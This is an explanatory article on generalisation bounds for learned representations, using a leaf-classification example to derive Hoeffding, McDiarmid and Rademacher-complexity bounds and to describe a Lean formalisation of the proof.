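# Empirical loss, complexity and slack: how generalisation bounds work for learned representations

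## Training loss, expected loss and the gap between them

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee on how much worse a trained model can do, on average, on new data than on its training examples. Such bounds are a central product of statistical learning theory, a field between statistics and computer science that took shape in the 1960s. They matter because the training score is the only score that is always available, and it is usually better than the model's score on new data.

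Many current models work in two stages. A representation turns the raw input into a list of features, and a head, often a very simple function, turns the features into a prediction. When people designed the features by hand, training only had to fit the head. Now it usually fits both, sometimes from different data, so a generalisation bound has to account for both. The basic quantities are the same as in the simplest case, and a small example is enough to define them.

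### Leaves, labels and losses

Suppose a plant nursery wants software that sorts photographs of leaves into healthy and diseased. An expert labels 200 photographs, which gives a sample of n = 200 pairs (x, y), where x is the photograph and y is its label. The theory treats these pairs as random draws from a data distribution P, which determines how often each kind of leaf occurs and how often a leaf with a given appearance is diseased. The nursery doesn't know P and has only the sample.

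The classical guarantees all assume that the draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every photograph comes from the same distribution P and none carries information about which others will appear. Two hundred pictures of one sick rose bush would not be independent. Pictures from a greenhouse would violate the assumption of identical distribution if the software were then used in an open field. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) compares this mismatch to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest.

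A loss function ℓ puts a price on each prediction. For leaves the natural choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The average loss of a predictor f over the whole distribution is its expected loss, L(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]. With the 0–1 loss, this is simply the probability of misjudging the next leaf. The average over the sample is the empirical loss, L̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). A predictor that gets 10 of the 200 photographs wrong has L̂(f) = 5%. Its L(f) remains unknown, because it depends on P, and the difference L(f) − L̂(f) is the generalisation gap. (Many authors write "risk" for these averages. "Generalisation error" is best avoided: some people use it for the gap, while Hajek and Raginsky (2019), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, use it for the expected loss itself.)

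Training picks f from a hypothesis class, a set of predictors chosen before seeing the data. Rosasco, in *Learning bounds for ERM*, writes a predictor as f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩, where Φ is the representation and the head w is a list of weights, one for each feature. For the leaves, Φ might return two numbers, the share of brown in the picture and the count of dark spots. The head would multiply each number by its weight, add the results and report disease when the total passes a threshold. If a botanist designed Φ, the hypothesis class contains only the possible heads, which correspond to all the ways of dividing a plane with a straight line. If training sets Φ as well, the class contains every combination of feature map and head, and it can be much richer.

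The class has to be restricted in some way. Nagler (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, proves a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that for any learning algorithm and any n, there is a distribution on which the algorithm mislabels, on average, at least a quarter of fresh examples, even though another algorithm would make no mistakes. The proof uses 2n equally likely inputs. A sample of size n leaves at least half of them unseen, and every labelling of the unseen inputs is compatible with the sample. Averaged over all these labellings, any algorithm mislabels half of the unseen inputs, which is at least a quarter of all inputs.

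### A predictor chosen before the data

If the nursery buys a finished predictor and uses its 200 photographs only to check it, the 200 losses are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean L(f), and L̂(f) is their average. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding showed how far such an average is likely to stray from its mean. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, in which a sum of n independent variables, the i-th of which lies in [aᵢ, bᵢ], exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

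For losses in [0, 1] the sum in the denominator is n. The danger here is a sample average that is too low, so one applies the inequality to 1 minus the loss and puts t = nε. The probability that L̂(f) falls short of L(f) by ε or more is then at most exp(−2nε²). Call this δ, the failure probability one is prepared to accept, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

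With n = 200 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is 0.087, so an empirical loss of 5% implies, with 95% confidence, that the expected loss is at most 13.7%. With 1,000 photographs, the term falls to 0.039. It shrinks in proportion to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as much data.

The margin of error does not depend on the predictor, which could be a single threshold or a network with a billion weights. Estimating the predictor's error rate is the same problem as estimating the bias of a coin, with a mistake in place of heads. Hajek and Raginsky begin their course with this coin problem and show that ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses are enough to estimate the bias to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For five percentage points at 95% confidence, 738 tosses are enough.

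### A predictor chosen because it fits

Training means searching the class for a predictor with a low loss on the sample (empirical risk minimisation), then reporting that predictor's loss on the same sample. Abu-Mostafa (2012), in *Is Learning Feasible?*, calls checking a fixed predictor "verification" rather than learning, and illustrates the difference with coins. A fair coin tossed ten times has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing heads every time. If a thousand fair coins are tossed ten times each, it is more likely than not that at least one will land heads every time.

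The same thing happens with classifiers. Suppose a fair coin decides the label of each of ten leaves, so that the pictures contain no information about the labels, and 1,000 classifiers have their answers fixed at random before the coin is tossed. Each classifier has a 1/1,024 chance of matching all ten labels. The chance that none of them does is (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37.6%, so the chance that at least one does is about 62%. (Abu-Mostafa's slide rounds the coin figure to 63%.) A classifier that matches all ten has an empirical loss of zero, but its expected loss is 50%, like that of all the others, because the next label is another coin toss.

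Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each classifier on its own. With n = 10 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.387, so the bound for a given classifier fails only if that classifier makes at most one mistake. This happens in about 1.1% of samples, within the permitted 5%. But the best of the thousand classifiers makes at most one mistake in all but about one sample in 49,000, so the bound almost always fails when applied to the best one.

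The proof fails when the choice of f depends on the sample, because it treats f as a constant. The same examples are then used both to choose the predictor and to measure its loss, and, as Rosasco points out, the average of L̂ for the chosen predictor no longer equals the average of its L. Each predictor can have its own small set of misleading samples, on which its L̂ is far below its L. These sets differ between predictors, and together they can cover nearly all possible samples. Fitting tends to select a predictor for which the given sample is misleading.

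We need a stronger statement, called uniform convergence, that the gap is small for every predictor in the class at once. It then holds for whichever predictor training returns. For a class of M predictors, an easy way to get this is to allow each predictor a failure probability of δ/M, since the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate chances. The margin becomes √((ln M + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). (Nagler's version has larger constants because it lets losses run from −B to B.) With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 predictors, the margin is 0.070, less than double the 0.039 for a single predictor. With ten photographs it is 0.70, so a perfect score on the coin-toss labels supports only the claim that the error is at most 70%, which is true but too weak to be useful.

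### The three-term bound

Heads with continuously adjustable weights form an infinite class, and ln M is then no help. The standard bound puts a different measure of richness in its place. For losses in [0, 1], with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2ℜ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here ℜ is the expected Rademacher complexity of the loss class, the set of functions that each map an example to one predictor's loss on it. This complexity measures how closely those functions can match random plus and minus signs.

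The empirical loss measures the predictor's mistakes on the training sample. The complexity term, 2ℜ, accounts for using that sample to choose the predictor from a class. It grows with the richness of the class and is the same whichever member training selects. The slack term allows for an unlucky sample. It equals the margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for one fixed predictor, so only the complexity term accounts for the search. In the coin-toss example, the classifier that fits the sample perfectly has an empirical loss of 0 and an expected loss of 0.5. The slack is 0.387, so the complexity term must be at least 0.113.

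A richer representation usually lets training reach a lower L̂, but it also raises ℜ. Whether the sum goes up or down depends on the case, and with a rich enough class the bound can exceed 100% even when the model does well. The bound is still standard teaching. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) has a section on it in the chapter on classification, alongside logistic regression and support vector machines.

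### Approximation and estimation error

People often confuse the three-term bound with another sum, which splits up the excess loss of a learned predictor f̂. Let L* be the lowest expected loss that any predictor could reach, and f_H the best predictor in the class. Then

L(f̂) − L* = [L(f̂) − L(f_H)] + [L(f_H) − L*].

The first bracket is the estimation error, the loss added by learning from a finite sample instead of P. The second is the approximation error, the loss added by restricting the search to this class.

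Suppose that in the nursery example 1% of leaves are impossible to judge from a photograph, the best straight-line head on the two features has an expected loss of 6%, and the trained predictor has a loss of 5% on the sample and an expected loss of 9%. The trained predictor's excess loss is then 8 points (9 − 1), of which 3 are estimation error (9 − 6) and 5 are approximation error (6 − 1). Its generalisation gap is 4 points (9 − 5). Excess loss compares the trained predictor's expected loss with that of other predictors, while the generalisation gap compares it with the same predictor's loss on the sample.

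The gap between training and expected loss can be large even when the estimation and approximation errors are both zero. This happens with coin-toss labels, where L* is 50% and every classifier attains it, but one that fits the training labels perfectly has a gap of 50 points. The gap can also be small when the approximation error is large. Suppose a class contains only one classifier, which labels every leaf "healthy". It has no estimation error and, on a reasonably large sample, hardly any gap. If 30% of the leaves are diseased, it is wrong 30% of the time, and almost all of that is approximation error.

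The gap and the estimation error are easy to confuse because they are related. Nagler shows that if f̂ fits the sample at least as well as f_H does, the estimation error is at most the largest gap in the class plus L̂(f_H) − L(f_H). Hoeffding's inequality bounds this last difference because f_H is a single predictor that does not depend on the sample. Uniform convergence therefore controls both the gap and the estimation error, but not the approximation error. Terminology adds to the confusion, since Rosasco calls the approximation error the "irreducible error" and uses "approximation error" for the error caused by adding a penalty to the training objective.

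### Where the theory came from

Vapnik and Chervonenkis drafted their results by July 1966, announced them in a three-page note in 1968, and published the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). Bottou (2013), in *In hindsight*, traces the true beginnings of statistical learning theory to the 1968 note. In its introduction, Vapnik and Chervonenkis already called a uniform law of large numbers necessary for building learning algorithms.

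The 1971 paper deals with the frequencies of events. A predictor getting an example wrong is an event, and its frequency in the sample is the empirical loss. Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured the richness of a class of events by its growth function m(r), the largest number of different subsets that the class can pick out of r examples. They proved that, for a sample of n ≥ 2/ε² examples, the chance that some event in the class has a frequency more than ε away from its probability is at most 4·m(2n)·exp(−ε²n/8). They also proved that m(r) is either 2ʳ for every r or at most rᵏ + 1 for some fixed k. In the latter case the bound tends to zero as n grows, so uniform convergence follows for every distribution. For example, rules that call a leaf diseased when its share of brown passes some threshold have m(r) = r + 1. With 10,000 photographs, the chance that some such rule has a sample error rate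 more than 12 percentage points away from its true error rate is at most 0.12%.

Leslie Valiant came to learning from the theory of computation. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) calls a class of logical rules learnable if some algorithm can find, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, a rule whose error is at most 1/h, in time polynomial in h, the size of the rule and the number of variables. Valiant used h to set both the error and the probability of failure, but remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. The modern definition uses ε for the error and δ for the probability of failure. In its name, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. According to Servedio, the great novelty was to give computing time and the amount of data equal weight.

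The PAC model assumes that the labels follow some unknown rule from a known class, so perfect prediction is possible in principle. Servedio justifies this partly by arguing that the data must contain some signal, since nobody could learn to predict fair-coin labels. The three-term bound doesn't need this assumption and holds for noisy labels, even coin tosses. For coin tosses, with probability at least 1 − δ, the right-hand side of the bound is at least 50% for every predictor in the class.

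## How the three-term bound is proved

The three-term bound must hold for a predictor that training picked because it did well on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality can't be applied to it directly. The proof therefore ignores training and bounds a single random quantity, the largest gap over all predictors in the class. This gap rarely rises far above its mean, which gives the slack term, and its mean is at most 2ℜ, which gives the complexity term. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gives the whole argument in about a page, and Sutherland (2023) goes through the same steps more slowly in *Rademacher Complexity*.

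From here on, z stands for a labelled example (x, y), ℓ(f, z) for the loss of f on z, and S for the sample z₁, …, zₙ. The examples are i.i.d. and all losses lie in [0, 1].

### The largest gap in the class

Define

G(S) = sup_f [L(f) − L̂(f)],

where f runs over the hypothesis class. The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no gap in the class exceeds. For a finite class it is simply the maximum. An infinite class may have no single worst predictor, only predictors whose gaps come closer and closer to G(S).

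Any predictor f̂ that training returns belongs to the class, so L(f̂) − L̂(f̂) ≤ G(S). This holds even if the training program has a bug, someone stops it early, or the nursery tries fifty settings and keeps the one it likes best. This generality can make the bound loose, because the predictor with the largest gap may be one that no sensible training procedure would return.

Nobody can calculate G(S), because L(f) depends on the unknown distribution P. But the value of G(S) changes only with the sample, so it has a mean and varies around that mean from sample to sample. The rest of the proof bounds the variation and then the mean.

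### Why no single example matters much

Suppose the nursery swaps one of its photographs, zₖ, for another, zₖ′. The expected loss L(f) doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the sample. The empirical loss L̂(f) changes by [ℓ(f, zₖ′) − ℓ(f, zₖ)]/n, which is at most 1/n in either direction because ℓ lies between 0 and 1.

Exchanging one example therefore moves every gap in the class by at most 1/n. No gap was larger than G(S) before the exchange, so none is larger than G(S) + 1/n after it. The same argument with the two samples swapped shows that G cannot fall by more than 1/n. With 200 photographs, exchanging one photograph moves the largest gap by at most half a percentage point.

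In 1989 the mathematician Colin McDiarmid published an inequality for functions with this property. In the form given by Hsu (2024), in *McDiarmid’s Inequality*, it concerns independent random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ and a function g whose value changes by at most cᵢ when only the i-th variable changes. For every t > 0,

P(g − E[g] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/Σcᵢ²).

For the largest gap every cᵢ is 1/n, so Σcᵢ² = 1/n and the right-hand side is exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

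G(S) ≤ E[G(S)] + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The last term is the slack term in its final form. It equals the margin for a single fixed predictor because Hoeffding's inequality is the special case of McDiarmid's in which g is an average. The largest gap is much more complicated than an average, since finding it would mean searching the entire class, but McDiarmid's inequality requires only that changing one example changes the gap by at most 1/n.

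### Where McDiarmid's inequality comes from

McDiarmid's inequality is proved by revealing the photographs one at a time. Let Mᵢ be the mean of G(S) when the first i photographs are known and the rest are still random. Then M₀ is E[G(S)] and Mₙ is G(S), so G(S) − E[G(S)] is the sum of the n steps Yᵢ = Mᵢ − Mᵢ₋₁. Each step Yᵢ has mean zero given the first i − 1 photographs.

Each step also lies in an interval of length cᵢ. Because the photographs are independent, the i-th one does not affect the distribution of the later ones, so two candidates for it can be compared with the later photographs held fixed. Swapping the candidates changes only one argument of G, which changes G by at most cᵢ, and averaging over the later photographs cannot make the difference larger. If the photographs were dependent, changing the i-th could also change the distribution of the later ones, and Mᵢ could move much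 further.

The remaining calculation is short. Hoeffding's lemma, an ingredient of his inequality, states that a variable Y with mean zero in an interval of length c satisfies E[exp(λY)] ≤ exp(λ²c²/8) for every λ. Applying it to the steps one after another gives

E[exp(λ(G − E[G]))] ≤ exp(λ²Σcᵢ²/8).

By Markov's inequality, a positive random variable X reaches a value a with probability at most E[X]/a. Taking X = exp(λ(G − E[G])) and a = exp(λt), with λ > 0, shows that G exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(λ²Σcᵢ²/8 − λt). This bound is smallest at λ = 4t/Σcᵢ², where the exponent is −2t²/Σcᵢ².

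The n steps could add up to as much as 1 if they all went the same way, but steps with mean zero mostly cancel, so their total is typically at most of order 1/√n.

### A second, imaginary sample

The remaining term, the mean of G, still contains the unknown L(f). To remove it, we introduce a second sample S′ = (z₁′, …, zₙ′) of n independent draws from the same distribution. The Binghamton University lecture notes *Rademacher complexity* stress that this "ghost sample" exists only in the proof, so the nursery doesn't have to take any extra photographs.

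Write L̂′(f) for the average loss of f on the ghost sample. Its mean is L(f), so

G(S) = sup_f E_S′[L̂′(f) − L̂(f)],

where E_S′ averages over ghost samples while S stays the same. Now move the average outside the supremum. This can only increase the value, for the same reason that a gambler who may pick a horse after each race wins at least as much, on average, as one who has to back the same horse every time. Averaging over S as well gives

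E[G(S)] ≤ E[sup_f (L̂′(f) − L̂(f))].

The right-hand side is the average difference someone would find if they were given a training set and a test set of equal size and picked the predictor whose test loss exceeds its training loss by the most. L(f) no longer appears, and P matters only as the source of the two samples.

### Random swaps and the factor of 2

Write the difference between the two averages example by example:

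L̂′(f) − L̂(f) = (1/n) Σ [ℓ(f, zᵢ′) − ℓ(f, zᵢ)].

Think of the leaves as arriving in pairs, with one leaf of each pair going into the real sample and the other into the ghost sample. Both come independently from the same distribution, so nothing would change statistically if a coin toss decided which leaf went where. Swapping the i-th pair reverses the sign of the i-th bracket. So let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability ½ (mathematicians call them Rademacher variables). Then

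E[sup_f (1/n) Σ (ℓ(f, zᵢ′) − ℓ(f, zᵢ))] = E[sup_f (1/n) Σ σᵢ(ℓ(f, zᵢ′) − ℓ(f, zᵢ))].

This is an exact equality, and the technique is called symmetrisation. Swapping the two leaves flips the sign of the bracket for every predictor at once, because every predictor is evaluated on the same exchanged pair. The signs have to flip together because the supremum is taken over all the predictors, so it would not be enough for each bracket, taken separately, to be as likely to be positive as negative.

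The right-hand side still involves both samples. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, since two people who may each choose a predictor for their own half do at least as well as one person who must use the same predictor for both. Hence the right-hand side is at most

E[sup_f (1/n) Σ σᵢℓ(f, zᵢ′)] + E[sup_f (1/n) Σ (−σᵢ)ℓ(f, zᵢ)].

The ghost sample has the same distribution as the real one, and the signs −σᵢ have the same distribution as the signs σᵢ, so both expectations equal the Rademacher complexity. The bound has a factor of 2 because the real sample and the ghost sample each contribute one copy of it.

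Formally, the empirical Rademacher complexity of the loss class on a sample S is

ℜ̂(S) = E_σ[sup_f (1/n) Σ σᵢℓ(f, zᵢ)],

where the average is over the random signs only and the sample stays fixed. The expected Rademacher complexity is its average over samples, ℜ = E[ℜ̂(S)].

With these definitions E[G(S)] ≤ 2ℜ. Together with McDiarmid's inequality, this shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every f in the class satisfies

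L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2ℜ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

which is the three-term bound. As a check, suppose the class contains a single predictor. Then the supremum has nothing to choose from, the signs average to zero, ℜ = 0, and the bound reduces to Hoeffding's.

Definitions vary between authors. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, multiply the sum by 2/n instead of 1/n and take its absolute value before the supremum. Sutherland notes that many sources use the absolute value, but says the version without it is more common in modern work. Taking the absolute value changes even the complexity of a single predictor, from zero to a positive number, unless all its losses on the sample are zero.

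### How much the two inequalities give away

Two steps in the bound on the mean are inequalities, and an example small enough to check by hand shows how much they loosen the bound. Suppose there are two photographs, a fair coin decides each label, and the class contains only the predictors "always healthy" and "always diseased". Both have an expected loss of 50%.

If the two labels agree, which happens half the time, one of the predictors has an empirical loss of zero and the largest gap is 0.5. If they differ, both predictors have an empirical loss of 0.5 and the largest gap is zero. The mean of G is therefore 0.25.

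We now add a ghost sample of two leaves. The largest difference between ghost loss and real loss is half the difference between the numbers of diseased leaves in the two samples. These numbers are equal with probability 6/16, differ by one with probability 8/16 and differ by two with probability 2/16. The largest difference in loss is therefore 0.375 on average.

To calculate the complexity, first suppose that both leaves are diseased. "Always healthy" has losses (1, 1) and "always diseased" has losses (0, 0). The best match with the random signs is 1 if both signs are plus and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.25. If the labels differ, the losses are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best match is ½ unless both signs are minus, when it is −½, so the average is again 0.25. Therefore 2ℜ = 0.5, which is twice the true mean of the largest gap.

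Moving the average outside the supremum raised the figure from 0.25 to 0.375, and splitting the supremum raised it to 0.5. As the sample grows, each step in this example multiplies the figure by a factor that approaches √2, so the bound on the mean stays twice as large as it needs to be, though both sides shrink at the same rate.

### From the gap to the estimation error

The same argument limits the estimation error, L(f̂) − L(f_H), where f_H is again the best predictor in the class. If f̂ has the lowest empirical loss, this error is at most the gap of f̂ plus L̂(f_H) − L(f_H). Sutherland applies the uniform bound to the gap of f̂ and Hoeffding's inequality to f_H, allowing each a failure probability of δ/2. With symmetrisation the result is

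L(f̂) − L(f_H) ≤ 2ℜ + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

The Binghamton notes use a uniform bound for both parts and get 4ℜ with the same slack. The additional 2ℜ is unnecessary because f_H is not chosen using the sample. If a bound on the average over samples is enough, the slack is also unnecessary, and the mean estimation error is at most 2ℜ.

### A version for the sample at hand

The nursery cannot calculate ℜ, because doing so requires averaging over samples from a distribution it doesn't know. It has all the inputs to ℜ̂(S), although according to *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*, the search over the class is computationally hard in some cases.

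Replacing ℜ by ℜ̂(S) takes a second use of McDiarmid's inequality. For any pattern of signs, changing one example changes the sum (1/n) Σ σᵢℓ(f, zᵢ) by at most 1/n for every f. The supremum, and its average over the signs, then also move by at most 1/n. So with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

ℜ ≤ ℜ̂(S) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The bound on the largest gap, with δ/2 in place of δ, fails with probability at most δ/2 as well:

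G(S) ≤ 2ℜ + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The chance that at least one of these statements fails is at most δ. If both hold, substituting the bound on ℜ into the bound on G shows that every f in the class satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2ℜ̂(S) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

One of the three square roots comes from the fluctuation of the largest gap. The other two come from the fluctuation of the complexity, because the bound includes twice the complexity. Using a complexity measured on a single sample therefore makes the slack more than three times as large as before.

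Applying McDiarmid's inequality only once, to G(S) − 2ℜ̂(S), slightly improves the bound by replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ). The mean of this difference is at most zero, and replacing one example changes it by at most 3/n.

### What happens when an assumption fails

Both McDiarmid's inequality and the swaps rely on the examples being independent. Suppose the nursery's 200 photographs show only 20 leaves, each photographed ten times. Replacing a leaf replaces ten photographs and can move the largest gap by 10/200, or 1/20. McDiarmid's inequality still applies with leaves as the independent units, but the slack is then that of a sample of 20. The swaps also have to exchange whole leaves, with one random sign for all ten photographs of a leaf, so the proof uses 20 independent signs instead of 200.

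Unlike McDiarmid's inequality, the ghost sample argument requires the examples to have identical distributions, because the ghost sample's average loss must have mean L(f), the loss on the distribution where the nursery will use the software.

The proof needs a bounded loss only for McDiarmid's inequality. If losses lie in [a, b] instead of [0, 1], one example can change the largest gap by at most (b − a)/n, and Sutherland's version of the slack has an additional factor of b − a. If the loss has no upper limit, as with the squared error of a predicted price, one example can change the gap by any amount, and the proof gives no slack term. Symmetrisation still shows that the mean of the largest gap is at most 2ℜ, as long as the averages involved exist.

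The class must be fixed in advance, because both McDiarmid's inequality and the swaps rely on this. Suppose someone trains a predictor and then declares that the class contains only that predictor. This class has zero complexity, so the bound would imply that the expected loss exceeds the training loss by no more than the slack. This almost always failed to hold for the best of 1,000 random classifiers. The proof breaks down because training on a swapped sample could return a different predictor, so the suprema before and after the swap would be taken over different classes. Replacing one example could likewise change the class and move the largest gap by much more than 1/n.

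A learned representation raises the same problem. If the nursery trains the feature map Φ on its 200 labelled photographs, freezes it and then calculates the complexity of the heads alone, it has again chosen the class after seeing the data. The class must include every feature map that training could have selected. If Φ comes from other photographs that are independent of the 200, it counts as fixed and only the heads contribute to ℜ.

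### The proof in Lean

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity and Dudley’s Entropy* (Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked version of the argument. The proof is written in Lean 4, a language in which a program verifies every logical step, and builds on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. It starts with the definitions of the two complexities, then covers symmetrisation, the limit on the effect of one example, a full proof of McDiarmid's inequality and the final bound. The paper also formalises complexity bounds for linear predictors. Earlier formal work by other researchers had covered simpler settings, such as neural networks whose weights come from a finite set.

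Sonoda and colleagues worked on the project for more than two years, mostly by hand. From mid-2025 they used generative AI for routine rewriting, but found that it could not reliably construct full proofs. *Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) describes a separate formalisation in which people designed the proof strategies and AI agents wrote the detailed proofs.

The constants in the Lean theorem look different from those above. Sonoda and colleagues assume that every function in the class lies between −b and b, and they bound the largest gap in either direction, sup_f |L̂(f) − L(f)|. One example can move this quantity by at most 2b/n, and with probability at least 1 − δ it is no more than

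2ℜ + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n),

where ℜ is the version of the complexity with absolute values. For losses in [0, 1] one can take b = 1, and the slack is then twice the one derived above, because the theorem allows for a range of length 2. Subtracting ½ from every loss leaves all the gaps unchanged, reduces b to ½ and brings back √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The subtraction can change the complexity a little when the definition includes absolute values, by at most 1/(2√n). Without them it has no effect.

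The published theorem uses the expected complexity. The project's code page, *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*, now also lists a checked theorem that uses the empirical complexity of the observed sample.

Sonoda and colleagues point out that the classical inequalities were mostly known already, but the formalisation clarified a condition that textbooks tend to leave in the background. A statement such as "the largest gap exceeds 0.1 with probability at most 5%" makes sense only if the set of samples with such a gap has a probability, which mathematicians call being measurable. For a countable class, one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, this set is measurable because it is the union of one measurable set for each predictor, and a countable union of measurable sets is measurable. But heads with real-valued weights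 form an uncountable class, and a union of uncountably many measurable sets need not be measurable. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* assumes in a footnote that the suprema are measurable and adds that this holds for the classes typically used in practice.

In Lean, such an assumption must be stated in the theorem, so Sonoda and colleagues first proved the bound for countable classes and then extended it. The extension requires the set of possible weights to be separable, meaning that it has a countable subset with members arbitrarily close to every point, just as there are fractions arbitrarily close to every real number. The loss on each example must also vary continuously with the weights, and a single limit b must hold for all the functions. Finally, the set of weights must be "first-countable", a technical condition that holds when the weights are ordinary lists of real numbers.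 Under these conditions, the supremum over all weights equals the supremum over the countable subset.

The gap also contains L(f), an average over the whole distribution, and the delicate step is showing that L(f) also varies continuously with the weights. This follows from continuity on each example and the common limit b. Sonoda and colleagues could not find these conditions stated together in the standard texts.

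The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The nursery's problem doesn't quite meet them, because the 0–1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 when the threshold passes a leaf and so does not vary continuously with the weights. The theorem for countable classes still applies if the weights are restricted to fractions, as the weights a computer stores always are.

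## Rademacher complexity: how it is calculated and why it is used

The complexity term in the three-term bound is an average over random signs. Suppose the nursery replaces the expert's labels with coin tosses, labelling each photograph +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and then searches its class for the classifier that agrees best with these labels. Nothing in a photograph predicts its coin toss, so on average any agreement beyond 50% comes from the freedom to choose among classifiers. Rademacher complexity measures that extra agreement.

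To put a number on it, let the classifiers output +1 for "diseased" and −1 for "healthy". The definition of the empirical complexity works for any class F of functions, not only for losses:

ℜ̂(F) = E_σ[sup_f (1/n) Σ σᵢf(xᵢ)].

A photograph adds 1/n to the sum if f agrees with its coin and subtracts 1/n if not. A classifier that disagrees with a fraction q of the coins has a match of 1 − 2q. So ℜ̂(F) = 1 − 2q̄, where q̄ is the lowest error rate the class can reach on a set of coin-toss labels, averaged over all possible sets.

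The three-term bound contains the complexity of the loss class, which is half that of the classifier class F. The 0–1 loss equals (1 − y·f(x))/2. The constant ½ is the same for every classifier, so it averages out against the random signs, and multiplying a random sign by −y gives another random sign. *Even More Rademacher* (2022), a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, shows that only the factor ½ in front of f remains. The complexity term 2ℜ therefore equals ℜ(F), the average of ℜ̂(F) over samples. If the best classifier still gets 45% of the coins wrong on average, the complexity term is 10 percentage points.

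### Three values worked out by hand

A class with a single classifier has complexity 0, as in the proof of the three-term bound.

At the other extreme, a class may be able to produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample. Some member then matches the coins perfectly however they fall, and the complexity is 1. The complexity term is 100 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous even after a perfect training score. (For this class Sutherland's 2023 notes put the bound at 2, which is the result if one forgets to halve. A newer version from UBC has 1.)

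Threshold classifiers lie in between. They output −1 when a leaf's share of brown is below some value and +1 when it is above. On three leaves, ordered from least to most brown, they can produce only four of the eight equally likely results of the three coin tosses: +++, −++, −−+ and −−−.

| Coins | A closest threshold pattern | Coins wrong | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| +++ | +++ | 0 | 1 |
| −++ | −++ | 0 | 1 |
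| −−+ | −−+ | 0 | 1 |
| −−− | −−− | 0 | 1 |
| ++− | +++ | 1 | 1/3 |
| +−+ | +++ | 1 | 1/3 |
| +−− | −−− | 1 | 1/3 |
| −+− | −−− | 1 | 1/3 |

The average match is (4 × 1 + 4 × 1/3)/8 = 2/3, so the complexity of this class on three points is 2/3.

The complexity falls as the number of leaves grows, because each extra leaf doubles the number of coin patterns but adds only one threshold pattern. With n leaves and the threshold after the k-th, n times the match equals the sum of all the signs minus twice the sum of the first k. The sum of all the signs is zero on average, and the sum of the first k behaves like a random walk as k increases. The complexity is therefore 2/n times the average highest point of a random walk of n steps, or roughly 1.6/√n. For 10,000 leaves it is 0.016.

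### Rules of calculation

Listing every sign pattern is infeasible for 10,000 photographs, so people use a few general rules. The simplest follow directly from the definition. Multiplying every function in a class by c multiplies the complexity by |c|. Adding the same fixed function to all of them leaves the complexity unchanged. If a class consists of all sums of a function from F and a function from another class G, its complexity is the complexity of F plus that of G.

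Replacing F with its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its functions with non-negative weights that sum to 1, does not change the complexity. The match of an average with the coins is the average of the individual matches, so it cannot exceed the best of them. This is useful for methods that combine many simple classifiers, but it applies only to the averages themselves, not to a majority vote based on them. For example, if the thresholds may also point the other way, with +1 below and −1 above, the patterns +−−, −−+ and +++ are all available on three leaves. Their average is (1/3, −1/3, 1/3), whose match with the coins +−+ is 1/3, no better than that of a single threshold. Taking the sign of each entry, as a majority vote does, gives +−+, which matches the coins perfectly.

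For a finite class of M functions there is Massart's lemma. Write a for the list of a function's n values on the sample, and suppose that none of these lists, taken as a vector, is longer than r. Let A be the average over the signs of the largest Σσᵢaᵢ. Then for every λ > 0

exp(λA) ≤ E[max_a exp(λΣσᵢaᵢ)] ≤ Σ_a E[exp(λΣσᵢaᵢ)] ≤ M·exp(λ²r²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. The second replaces the largest of M positive numbers by their sum. The third uses the independence of the signs and the fact that (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2 is at most exp(x²/2). Taking logarithms and setting λ = √(2 ln M)/r gives A ≤ r√(2 ln M), and hence

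ℜ̂(F) ≤ r√(2 ln M)/n.

For classifiers with outputs ±1, r = √n and the right-hand side becomes √((2 ln M)/n). With M = 1,000 classifiers and n = 1,000 photographs, this is about 0.118.

M counts only the distinct patterns that a class produces on the sample, so the lemma also covers some infinite classes. There are infinitely many thresholds, for example, but they produce at most n + 1 patterns on n leaves. For 10,000 leaves, the lemma gives a bound of 0.043, compared with the true value of 0.016. Most of the excess comes from the logarithm, which the exact calculation doesn't have.

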